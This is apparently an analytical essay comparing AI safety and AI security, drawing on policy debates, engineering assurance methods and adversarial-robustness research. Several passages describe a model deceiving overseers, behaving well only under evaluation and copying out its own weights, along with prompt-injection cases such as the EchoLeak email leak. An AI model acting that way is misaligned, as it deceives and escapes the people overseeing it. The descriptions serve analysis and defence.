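Some of Yampolskiy's own examples of AI failure involve no attacker. The 2016 timeline of AI failures excludes hacking and other intentional causes, and it includes a patrol robot that collided with a child. Scott and Yampolskiy classify failures as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. One that they class as negligent is an Amazon warehouse robot puncturing a container of bear spray, and it is hard to see how cybersecurity would have helped in that case.

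In his November post *AI Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) divides the subject more loosely, into "security of AI, security with AI, and security from AI". He doesn't define the three phrases, but security of AI would presumably include protecting a model from theft or poisoning, and security with AI would include using a model to find flaws in software. Security from AI would protect people from what AI does.

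Much of what others call safety could fit under security from AI, though it is unclear whether Schneier would include accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues classify using AI to detect intruders and repair insecure code as systemic safety. In Schneier's terms, that is security with AI, so people can reasonably claim the same work for either field. Schneier thinks researchers should know which of the three topics they are working on, and that the community should work on all of them.

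### What people read into the British institute's new name

When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, people disagreed about whether its work had changed. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities it had always had. He added in a letter to a select committee (UK Parliament, 2025) that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in a government press release that its focus "from the start has been on security".

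This is partly true, since the institute's first plans already covered weapons and cyberattacks. But they also covered loss of control over AI, which need not involve a human attacker, whereas every example of a risk in Kyle's letter involves a human culprit.

In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American group, objected to the new focus on misuse. It said this focus was limited to harms with "a clear perpetrator", and warned that AI could malfunction in electricity grids, financial markets or war without anyone misusing it. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is safe.

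Other critics were more concerned about bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the government risked neglecting a range of harms it had promised to tackle through its own institute, according to LBC. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle insisted the work "won't change", while his department announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. These statements can both be true only if bias was never a significant part of the work. Kyle maintained that it wasn't, but Birtwistle's account of the government's promises calls that into question.

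In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the UK institute's change of name and its partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. It warned that those uses carry serious risks of their own, partly because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. On that view, an institute could add "security" to its name while helping to put insecure systems into more dangerous settings.

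The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made nearly the opposite complaint. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti thought the institute was still too concerned with a narrow set of risks, and would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using the technology.

By July 2026, there was yet another interpretation of the new name. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, attributes the change to a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. The entry gives the wrong month for the renaming, so it is weak evidence of what ministers intended. But it shows that readers can disagree about whether "security" is broader or narrower than "safety". The Center for AI Policy did not think the name was worth arguing about, as long as an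 institute worked on both misuse and the technical risks of the systems themselves.

### When the model is the adversary

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind might prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at a wide range of tasks. The paper groups risks that need similar defences, and those defences depend heavily on who the adversary is.

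| Risk | Adversary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A hacker gets a model's help to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The model | A model gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | Nobody | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Nobody in particular | People gradually lose control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities |

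Drawing the line at intent makes misalignment awkward to classify. If only human intentions count, a model that deceives its developers is a safety problem, because no person meant any harm. But the developers need defences like those they would use against a spy. Shah and colleagues treat the model as an "untrusted insider", like an employee with a pass to the building. Their first line of defence is to train the model to have the right goals. In case that fails, they also limit its access and monitor its actions.

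A misaligned model also weakens the evidence from ordinary tests. Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't share, and disempowers them to achieve it. Such a model could behave well whenever it thought someone was evaluating it. A low failure rate in testing would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves afterwards, even if developers drew the test questions at random from real use.

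Villa and colleagues do not list the model itself as an attacker, so their definitions would put a deceptive model in the same category as a cruise control system that follows too closely.

Shah and colleagues also use "adversary" broadly. They define misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developers' intent, but by their definition a model can "know" something it cannot express. The cause of the harm only has to be present in the model or its training, so that someone could in principle predict the harm from them. A model that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is therefore misaligned, although few people would call it an adversary. A model that tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the cause lies outside the model.

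The four groups are not meant to cover every case or to be mutually exclusive. A misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company, which would be misuse as well as misalignment. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a passing car has no obvious place in the table, because that person is an adversary but neither the car's user nor its model.

Another reason to study the two adversaries together is that defending against one may help the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, a model that follows instructions more faithfully may be less likely to pursue goals of its own but more useful to a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment need not increase this risk in principle. But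 a team responsible only for misalignment could make this trade-off without noticing, and the misuse team might not find out until the model was finished.

### Defined by intent, grouped by defence

Even researchers who accept the intent line find it hard to organise their work around it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the risks of AI agents, adopts Lin and colleagues' intent-based definitions. But it then divides the risks into "safety and robustness" and "privacy and system security", and counts resistance to attackers as part of robustness.

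As a result, the first risks the survey discusses under safety and robustness are poisoned data and adversarial inputs. Prompt injection appears there too, although the survey's introduction to risks has already listed it as a security threat. One example is EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email that made the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. This is a security problem by the definition the survey adopts.

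Qi, Li and colleagues grouped the topics by defence, which they consider compatible with defining them by intent. Safety and robustness both rely on enforcing constraints and preparing models for unfamiliar conditions, while privacy and security both rely on access rules, encryption and monitoring. Grouping by defence is reasonable because a reader who wants to protect an agent needs to know which defences to use more than how to classify the problem.

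The defences also overlap. The survey's safety chapter recommends preventing harm by giving an agent as few permissions as possible, limiting its credentials and running its actions in an isolated environment. These are standard security measures, and they work in both fields because they limit what the agent can do. For example, an agent that cannot transfer money will not do so by mistake, on a criminal's instructions or in pursuit of its own goals.

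### Blurred responsibility and missing harms

Fearnley and Habli's account of concept creep suggests one objection to a single field, that people can no longer work out what to do from a word that covers too much. If everyone is responsible for "safety", the perception team may assume that the security team has dealt with doctored signs, and the security team may assume that the perception team has.

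*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* relates safety to security in three different ways. Its introduction first separates undesirable behaviour from adversarial threats and promises to use the definitions consistently. Two subsections later, it treats security as part of safety. A few pages after that, the researchers say they will use the two words interchangeably because both kinds of problem can hurt users. These shifting definitions would be little help to someone who had to divide the work between two teams.

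Supporters can reply that a single field doesn't require a single team. Hendrycks and colleagues list four problems, Schneier lists three topics, and a hospital has many departments that all exist to treat patients. The reply is sound, but it moves the boundary dispute inside the field, because somebody still has to decide whether prompt injection belongs to the people who train the model or the people who control its permissions. The advantage of a single field is that one manager can be responsible for the outcome and would have no reason to reject a report because it concerned the wrong kind of harm.

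The other objection applies mainly to making security the wider field. People who look for attackers may neglect harm that involves no attacker, such as a biased hiring system or a wrong diagnosis. The critics of the British institute feared this, and Chris Sestito of HiddenLayer gave Axios a related warning that overly rigid definitions could backfire because problems with bias and content can quickly get out of control.

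Shah and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that the defences developers already need against adversaries should be strong enough to prevent harm from mistakes too. For other situations, they rely on ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system in stages or checking its actions before it carries them out. They consider severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan.

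This works best when a mistake and an attack would cause harm by the same route. A limit on how much money an agent can transfer restrains a confused agent as well as a hijacked one. It works less well when the agent is supposed to be able to take the harmful action. The agent that cancelled the doctor's appointment had permission to edit the calendar, and there was no intruder to detect. Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm on a scale that affects humanity, so their argument was not meant to cover a missed appointment. But an organisation that copied their priorities for everyday products would miss many failures of this kind.

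Even if the wider field is called "safety", harmless-looking requests may still get little attention. The NVIDIA and Lakera researchers released records of 10,796 runs of a research assistant, split into a security half and a safety half. Both halves are mostly attacks, and only 400 of the runs are benign.

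## The case for two disciplines and one argument about the whole system

An organisation can keep safety and security specialists in separate groups and make both contribute to a single argument that the finished system is safe, including when somebody attacks it. This helps stop problems from being missed because each group assumes the other is handling them. Qi and colleagues take roughly this position on AI. They want risk management to include the aims of both fields explicitly, whichever definitions people prefer. Otherwise, researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and assume they cover attacks, while the officials who write the rules assume they don't.

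### Four differences

Qi and colleagues compare the fields on four points.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| What people protect | The surroundings, from the system | The system, from attackers |
| Threat model | Mostly accidents and unintended flaws | Opponents who adapt |
| How they frame the problem | Reduce the expected loss | Reduce the greatest loss an attacker can cause |
| Governance, in aviation | Aircraft standards and operating procedures | Passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors, air police |

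The different ways of framing a problem help explain why people disagree about chatbot safeguards. Developers collect requests that a model should refuse and train it to comply with them less often, which reduces the average loss over a fixed list. This makes harmful answers to ordinary requests rarer, but gives much less protection against someone who searches for a wording the list doesn't cover. Sceptics sometimes conclude from jailbreaks that the safeguards are worthless.

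Qi and colleagues disagree, because a safeguard can reduce accidental harm and still fail against attackers. A child-resistant cap on a pill bottle is useful even though any poisoner can open it. Qi and colleagues want testers to judge safeguards separately for each purpose. They cite a precedent from image recognition, where Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that a defence attackers had already beaten still made a model substantially more robust to common disturbances.

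A team that thinks only about attackers might therefore discard a simple filter that prevents accidents, while one that thinks only about accidents might overlook how much harm a determined attacker could do. Qi and colleagues saw an imbalance toward accidents in developers' reports on their language models. In Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, they found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. But a word count is weak evidence, since a developer can discuss jailbreaks without using the word "security".

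Governments have their own reason to keep safety and security distinct. American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because sharing the latter could expose weaknesses in American systems. They had to be clear about which they were offering, particularly in Chinese and Russian, which each use a single word for both. Qi and colleagues expect similar misunderstandings if one country proposes an agreement on "AI safety" without saying that it covers security.

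### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

Engineers of hazardous equipment were combining safety and security long before chatbots could be jailbroken. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) used the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They warned that engineers could no longer rely on an "air gap", a physical separation from outside networks, to protect a safety system. The gap often did not exist, and these systems ran on ordinary commercial hardware and software.

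As Zhao explains, the slogan means that a security problem can defeat an argument for safety. It does not make security a branch of safety, and it does not apply to every component. A blog from Imperial College London mentions the objection that a safe system can include insecure components if their effects are limited. For example, an intruder who takes over a car's radio cannot crash the car if the radio is not connected to the brakes or any other safety-critical part. The slogan is therefore more convincing when "it" means the whole system.

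Bloomfield and colleagues tried out the idea on an outline safety case (an assurance case about safety) for a device such as a medical infusion pump. They divided the main claim, that the device works acceptably in use, into smaller ones: staff know how to use the pump and configure it correctly, the supplier delivers a device equivalent to the one that evaluators tested, and the pump will keep working acceptably.

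Then they asked how an attacker would affect each claim. The hazards stayed the same, since an overdose harms the patient whoever caused it, but the engineers might have to re-estimate how likely each hazard was to cause an accident. The claim about the future had covered only benign events, such as a failed component, so they added malicious ones. They also added confidentiality, because stolen product details could help someone plan an attack. The evidence became less certain too, because an attacker could corrupt a software tool so that it inserted harmful code or failed to report a fault.

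The exercise shows how much of a safety argument can depend on nobody interfering. It was a simplified example on paper, so it is not evidence that the method makes pumps safer.

Another reason to keep both kinds of specialist is that safety and security can conflict, and someone has to argue for each side before the trade-off can be settled sensibly. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security measures can conflict with reliability and availability. A pump that locks after three wrong passwords is harder to tamper with, but it might also lock out a nurse in an emergency. Conversely, Zhao notes that emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic connections, which exist for safety, give attackers new ways in.

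### A safety case meets a malicious update

Working through Zhao's software update example shows how an attack defeats a carmaker's claim that it has a safeguard for every hazardous situation its engineers identified.

Suppose one of those situations is a pedestrian crossing the road at dusk. The engineers set the car to slow down whenever its software is at least 20% confident that it has detected a person. They test this threshold on many dusk drives, and the car slows down in time. Similar evidence for the other hazards on the list supports the overall claim that the car is acceptably safe.

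An attacker then gets past the signature check meant to confirm that an update came from the carmaker. The attacker's update raises the threshold from 20% to 95%, so the car no longer slows down for people it is unsure about. In an assurance case, this attack is a defeater, a reason to doubt the claim despite the evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires engineers to consider defeaters explicitly.

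A longer list of hazards would not repair the argument, because the pedestrian at dusk was already on the list. The test results are still correct, but they describe software the car no longer runs. The carmaker had assumed that cars on the road would run the software its engineers tested. Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar assumption explicit in their pump case, which includes the claim that the supplier delivers a device equivalent to the tested one.

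Zhao would have reviewers ask for a threat model, evidence that the signature check works, and security controls on the supply chain. Bloomfield and colleagues add plans for future attacks, and suggest matching claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them. The carmaker could also limit the damage from an update that gets through. It might divide the work like this:

| What the carmaker has to show | Evidence | Who supplies it |
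|---|---|---|
| It knows who might tamper with updates, and how | A threat model | Security team |
| The car rejects updates without a valid signature | The design of the check and the results of attempts to get past it | Security team and the supplier of the update software |
| Nobody can steal the signing key or slip code into a genuine update | Records of key storage, access rights and checks on suppliers | Software release team and suppliers |
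| A bad update would do limited harm | Tests of a separate braking system with the threshold set wrongly | Safety team |
| The company will notice new attacks and respond | Monitoring and a rehearsed plan for withdrawing updates | Security team, with the safety team reassessing the hazards |

Suppliers could present their evidence as assurance cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, so that a manufacturer can build on those of its suppliers. The carmaker would still have to check that the suppliers' assumptions match its own practices. For example, a supplier may have shown that its software rejects forged updates as long as the signing key stays secret, but that evidence would not apply if the carmaker kept the key on a shared laptop.

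Under the repaired claim, the carmaker can argue only that the car is acceptably safe against the attackers in its threat model while the defences hold. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that defences weaken as attackers and technology improve, which may shorten the equipment's service life. Engineers can measure how fast a brake pad wears, but a signature check may become useless as soon as someone publishes a way round it.

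### Finding the attack before the attacker does

The carmaker would prefer to find such defeaters while it is still designing the car. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard-finding method that starts from commands instead of broken parts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk of losing control over AI and explains that the underlying theory treats accidents as a problem of control rather than failure.

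An analyst first decides which accidents to prevent, then draws a diagram of what controls what. For each command, the analyst looks for the four kinds of unsafe control action listed in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). For example, a car might fail to brake for a stop sign, brake on an empty motorway, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. The analyst then works out what could cause each one and writes requirements to prevent it.

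Young and Leveson extended the method to cover attacks and called the extension STPA-Sec. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), STPA-Sec concentrates on controlling a system's vulnerabilities rather than avoiding threats. A car might brake too late because snow covers a sign, because someone has put stickers on the sign, or because a forged update has changed a threshold. The analyst can therefore use one diagram to derive both a safety requirement, such as slowing down near an unreadable sign, and a security requirement, such as rejecting forged updates.

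*A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) gives the example of a reconnaissance aircraft that stalls because a turning command lasts too long. The aircraft will stall whether a confused pilot or an intruder prolonged the turn, so intent matters little at the start of the analysis. Intent becomes important later, when engineers choose a defence, because an intruder may try to get round it.

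Johnson and Kelly (2019) report in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that STPA-Sec had significant limitations when other researchers tried it on a real car project. The method was most useful at the concept stage, and it could not by itself meet all the needs of a joint safety and security case.

They add that no method for merging safety and security work had become widely used. They consider such methods unrealistic because these pay too little attention to differences between the professions. Safety engineers tend to value openness and assume that operators mean well, while security engineers may rely on secrecy and assume an intelligent opponent.

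Johnson and Kelly instead propose that the two teams work separately but must exchange information at fixed points. Each team records its claims and evidence in a model that links them to the other team's. If a security engineer changes the entry for a vulnerability, the entries for related hazards change too. The people responsible for the safety of the pedestrian at dusk would therefore learn of a flaw in the signature check. Without the link, they might never reopen a finished analysis.

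### From the input to the edge of the system

Both the assurance case and STPA apply to a whole car, not just its image classifier. This wider scope matters even if the classifier works perfectly. Guidance from the University of York describes how an autonomous vehicle could crash into obstacles its sensors had detected if the component that sets its target speed received falsified data.

Some researchers want AI developers to look at whole systems too. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think is required. In Zhao's summary, they would trust the learned component less and surround it with monitors, external guards and simpler parts that engineers can justify more easily.

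Khlaaf borrows a concept from driverless cars, the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular design, rather than a "generic" vehicle, against specific requirements. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model.

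Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply this argument to misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email and an honest one may both ask an employee to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model writing the email doesn't have access to. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

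This approach distinguishes safety from security by asking which attacks can enter the system and what harm the system can cause outside it, rather than whether someone chose an input to cause harm. If stickers cover a stop sign, the safety case must still show that the car will stop, and security specialists supply part of the evidence.

The result depends on what counts as the system. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that make an AI agent request a bank transfer. A reviewer who looks only at the model sees a successful attack. If the bank asks the user to confirm the transfer and the user declines, a reviewer who looks at the whole service sees an attack that manipulated the agent but did no financial harm. The first question that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* is "What is the system?"

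### Models with no fixed use

A general-purpose model may be used in a hospital, in a school or by a fraudster, so its developer cannot list its hazards the way a carmaker can list a car's. Khlaaf accepts that the number of possible applications makes the risk of such a model "intractable" to evaluate, and concludes that people should assess one application at a time. But before most of those applications exist, the developer has to decide whether to release the model.

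One response is to divide the argument between work on models and work on systems in their context of use, which McDermid, Jia and Habli call "upstream" and "downstream" in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Upstream work examines whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A hospital could take the developer's evidence on these points, much as a carmaker uses a supplier's assurance case, and add its own evidence about patients, staff and medical records. The developer's tests would be part of the argument but could not alone show that the hospital's system was safe.

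Some safeguards still belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules are unhelpful.

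The objection is hardest to answer for models whose weights anyone can download. A fraudster who runs a copy controls the whole system around it, so no defender can add a monitor or require confirmation. Email scanners may still catch the fraudster's messages. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that an attacker building a biological weapon would also need materials and laboratory skills. Developers of the most capable models have not relied on those obstacles alone, and their frontier safety frameworks make resistance to jailbreaks a condition for release.

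### Whether the teams will talk

Even when the system is clearly defined, safety and security teams can fail to tell each other what they know. Johnson and Kelly note that the two teams often work in different places and that security teams tend to be smaller, so their members may miss the meetings where decisions get made. Several major security patches can also arrive before a full joint analysis is finished. And the teams have to restrict who sees the safety argument, since it would be useful to an attacker.

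Medical devices show what can happen when nobody requires coordination. Qi and colleagues recount that American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity too, and that legislation followed in 2022. The general duty to manage risk had evidently not been enough to ensure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity.

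Engineers in other sectors have made some progress. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, built its guidance for joint arguments on Johnson and Kelly's framework. But in *Security Informed Safety* (2025), the club's working group still found little guidance on how to structure such an argument, twelve years after Bloomfield and colleagues outlined one. In industrial control, Control Global's trade blog post *Secure-by-design is not the same as safe-by-design* complains that safety and cybersecurity organisations do not talk to each other enough.

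Direct evidence that joint arguments prevent harm is harder to find. Johnson and Kelly's 2019 paper lists expected benefits, not results from a trial. The best support for their approach is therefore indirect. Safety and security specialists working separately can miss attacks that defeat a safety case, and attempts to merge the two professions have not been widely adopted.

Some AI companies have begun by covering both subjects in one document. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines safety and security separately but covers both in one taxonomy, with 40 attack techniques and 25 categories of harmful content. It describes an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a content filter while also stealing training data. A shared list could help two teams recognise that they are handling the same incident, but it doesn't show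 whether a particular product is safe. Cisco also has a commercial interest in companies taking such threats seriously.

AI security specialists are still working out how to share information among themselves. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents as the second most important priority. Their agenda also included common terminology. Security specialists may therefore be unable to tell a safety team promptly about a new attack, because they may not have heard about it themselves.

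## Whether natural change and attack cause the same errors

If snow and an attacker's stickers make a classifier fail for the same reason, safety and security teams could share test results and fixes. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to merge research on attacks with research on rare events depends on a similar assumption. Researchers have studied the question longest in image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class from a fixed list.

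"The same errors" can mean that attacks and natural changes exploit the same weakness in the model. It can also mean that the errors have the same remedy, so that training against one kind also protects against the other. Or it can mean that the errors look the same, so that nobody can tell from the image whether an attacker was involved. One of these claims can be true while the others are false, so errors that look alike may still need different remedies.

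### From random noise to the nearest error

The best evidence for a common cause comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They studied Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random number to every colour value in an image. The result looks a little like the grain in a photo taken in poor light. The standard deviation of the random numbers, s, measures how strong the noise is.

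A digital image is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The distance d from a correctly classified photo to the nearest image that the model gets wrong is the size of the smallest change an attacker needs to make.

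Now suppose that the errors near this photo fill a half-space. This means that a flat boundary separates the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Noise moves the photo in all 150,528 dimensions at once, but sideways movement never crosses the boundary. Only the movement straight towards it matters, and that movement is a single random number with standard deviation s. The model makes an error when this number is greater than d, so its error rate m is

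m = Φ(−d/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −sΦ⁻¹(m)

An engineer can therefore measure how often random noise causes an error and calculate how close the nearest error is, without attacking the model.

For example, s could be 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to full brightness. If the model then misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of a photo, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noise is much longer. Its squared length grows by about s² for every dimension, so its typical length is s√150,528, or about 39. An attacker who knows the right direction can cause an error with a change about 170 times smaller than the noise. Spread evenly over the image, that change would be far less than one step between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file.

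Making the model more reliable in noise helps surprisingly little against this attacker.

| Error rate in noise (s = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million makes accidents 10,000 times rarer but only about doubles the change an attacker needs to make. The failure rate for accidents is therefore a poor guide to the risk of attack, even though an accident and an attack can cause the same error.

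The disparity also grows with the size of the image, because the length of the noise increases with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the distance to the nearest error depends only on s and m. Ford and colleagues give the example of a 32 by 32 pixel image, which has 3,072 numbers. Noise with s = 0.1 then has a typical length of 5.54, and the nearest error is a little over 20 times closer.

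### How flat the boundary is

The boundary of a real neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far off their prediction was. For each test photo, they found the noise level at which the model made errors 1% of the time, then ran an attack algorithm to look for the nearest error. They used classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

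For most photos, the distance to the nearest error was close to the prediction. The model that departed most from the prediction had undergone adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered by an attack algorithm. Its errors were further away than predicted, but the algorithm can miss the nearest error, so some of the true distances may be shorter.

The fit can be much worse for a single picture. When noise with s = 0.08 was added to a photo of a panda, one classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy versions a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189. But an attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than predicted. Ford and colleagues also found that an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits resisted small attacks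 better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far a typical noisy image can be from an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. If a model misclassifies a share m of the noisy versions of a photo, and m is less than half, then at least half of those versions are within −sΦ⁻¹(m) of an error. A half-space is the most favourable shape for the model, because any other arrangement of errors with the same error rate puts them at least as close to the typical noisy image.

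The theorem measures distances from noisy images, so it doesn't prove that a clean photo has an error nearby. But it does imply that a classifier that sometimes fails on noisy images is open to small attacks on those images. No training method can prevent this without changing the error rate in noise.

All of this supports a common cause for errors in Gaussian noise and errors under faint, deliberate alterations. It gives much less support for a common cause in the stop sign example, because the formula doesn't describe changes like snow or stickers. Snow completely hides part of a sign instead of adding a little randomness everywhere, and stickers are plainly visible.

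### Useful patterns that break easily

The geometry shows that errors are close but doesn't explain what the model has learned that puts them there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that models learn patterns that help to classify images but that a tiny change can reverse.

They define a feature as any number that a program could compute from an image, such as how furry the animal in it looks. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

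E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so on average after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change d to every image:

E[min y·f(x+d)] > 0

A pattern can pass the first test and fail the second. Ears might pass both, while a faint texture that happens to be more common in photos of cats might pass only the first. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not push a model to rely on ears rather than texture.

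To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they altered a photo of a dog very slightly until an existing classifier identified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new classifier on the altered photos and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

The new classifier did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing about real cats.

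| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos | Accuracy on ordinary photos from a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set for the last row, every photo that looks like a dog might have the label "cat", so a model that learned what dogs look like would get real dogs wrong. The new classifier still got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photos right, so it must have learned largely from patterns that people would miss.

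Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that contained mostly the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with good accuracy under attack, so the weakness lies partly in the data, not only in the training method. This would explain why an attack designed for one classifier often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile patterns from similar photos.

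This explanation is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that do not rely on these patterns, and that Gabriel Goh traced a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment to robust features that had leaked through. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to a rival explanation, superposition, which is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another.

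If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most attacks, a model that depends on a faint texture should also make errors when an ordinary change, such as a new camera or a different file format, disturbs that texture. They did not test this, but Ford and colleagues came across what looks like an example. One of their classifiers got 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures right, but only 10% when such pictures were saved as compressed JPEG files. The compression was not an attack, and people could hardly see the difference it made.

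### Training against one and testing on the other

If one weakness caused both kinds of failure, models that resist attacks should also resist natural changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) looked for this pattern in 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions.

They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model gets 80% of ordinary photos right and 75% of a new set, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second model is better on the new photos, but it also lost 14 percentage points where the first lost only five. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models to work out what accuracy on the new photos one would expect from a given accuracy on the old ones. Then they calculated

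effective robustness = actual accuracy on the new photos − expected accuracy

One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photos that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's original test set. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to small attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of −0.05).

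Taori and colleagues also tested blur, simulated snow and other corruptions produced by software. These involve no attacker, yet robustness to them had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2. The results separate laboratory changes from the differences between real sets of photos more clearly than they separate attacks from accidents, so they do not establish that attacks and accidents are different problems. ImageNetV2 is also a weak guide to snow-covered signs, because it is not a set of photos taken in bad weather.

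The exceptions included two sets of neighbouring video frames, on which adversarially trained models had 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, much like the images in adversarial training. But that training also made the models less accurate in general, and a typical ordinary model still got more of the difficult frames right. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

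Training on larger and more varied collections of photos was the only measure that helped against several natural changes, but it did not help every time, and the gains were small. The best such model reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Ford and colleagues had more encouraging results with corruptions. Both adversarial training and training on noisy images improved average accuracy on a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, but accuracy fell sharply on some of them. On images with severely reduced contrast, the adversarially trained model got 55% right, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. Both kinds of training also made models worse in simulated fog. A carmaker that chose such a model to protect against attackers could end up with a car that recognizes objects less accurately in fog.

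### Why protection against attack can backfire

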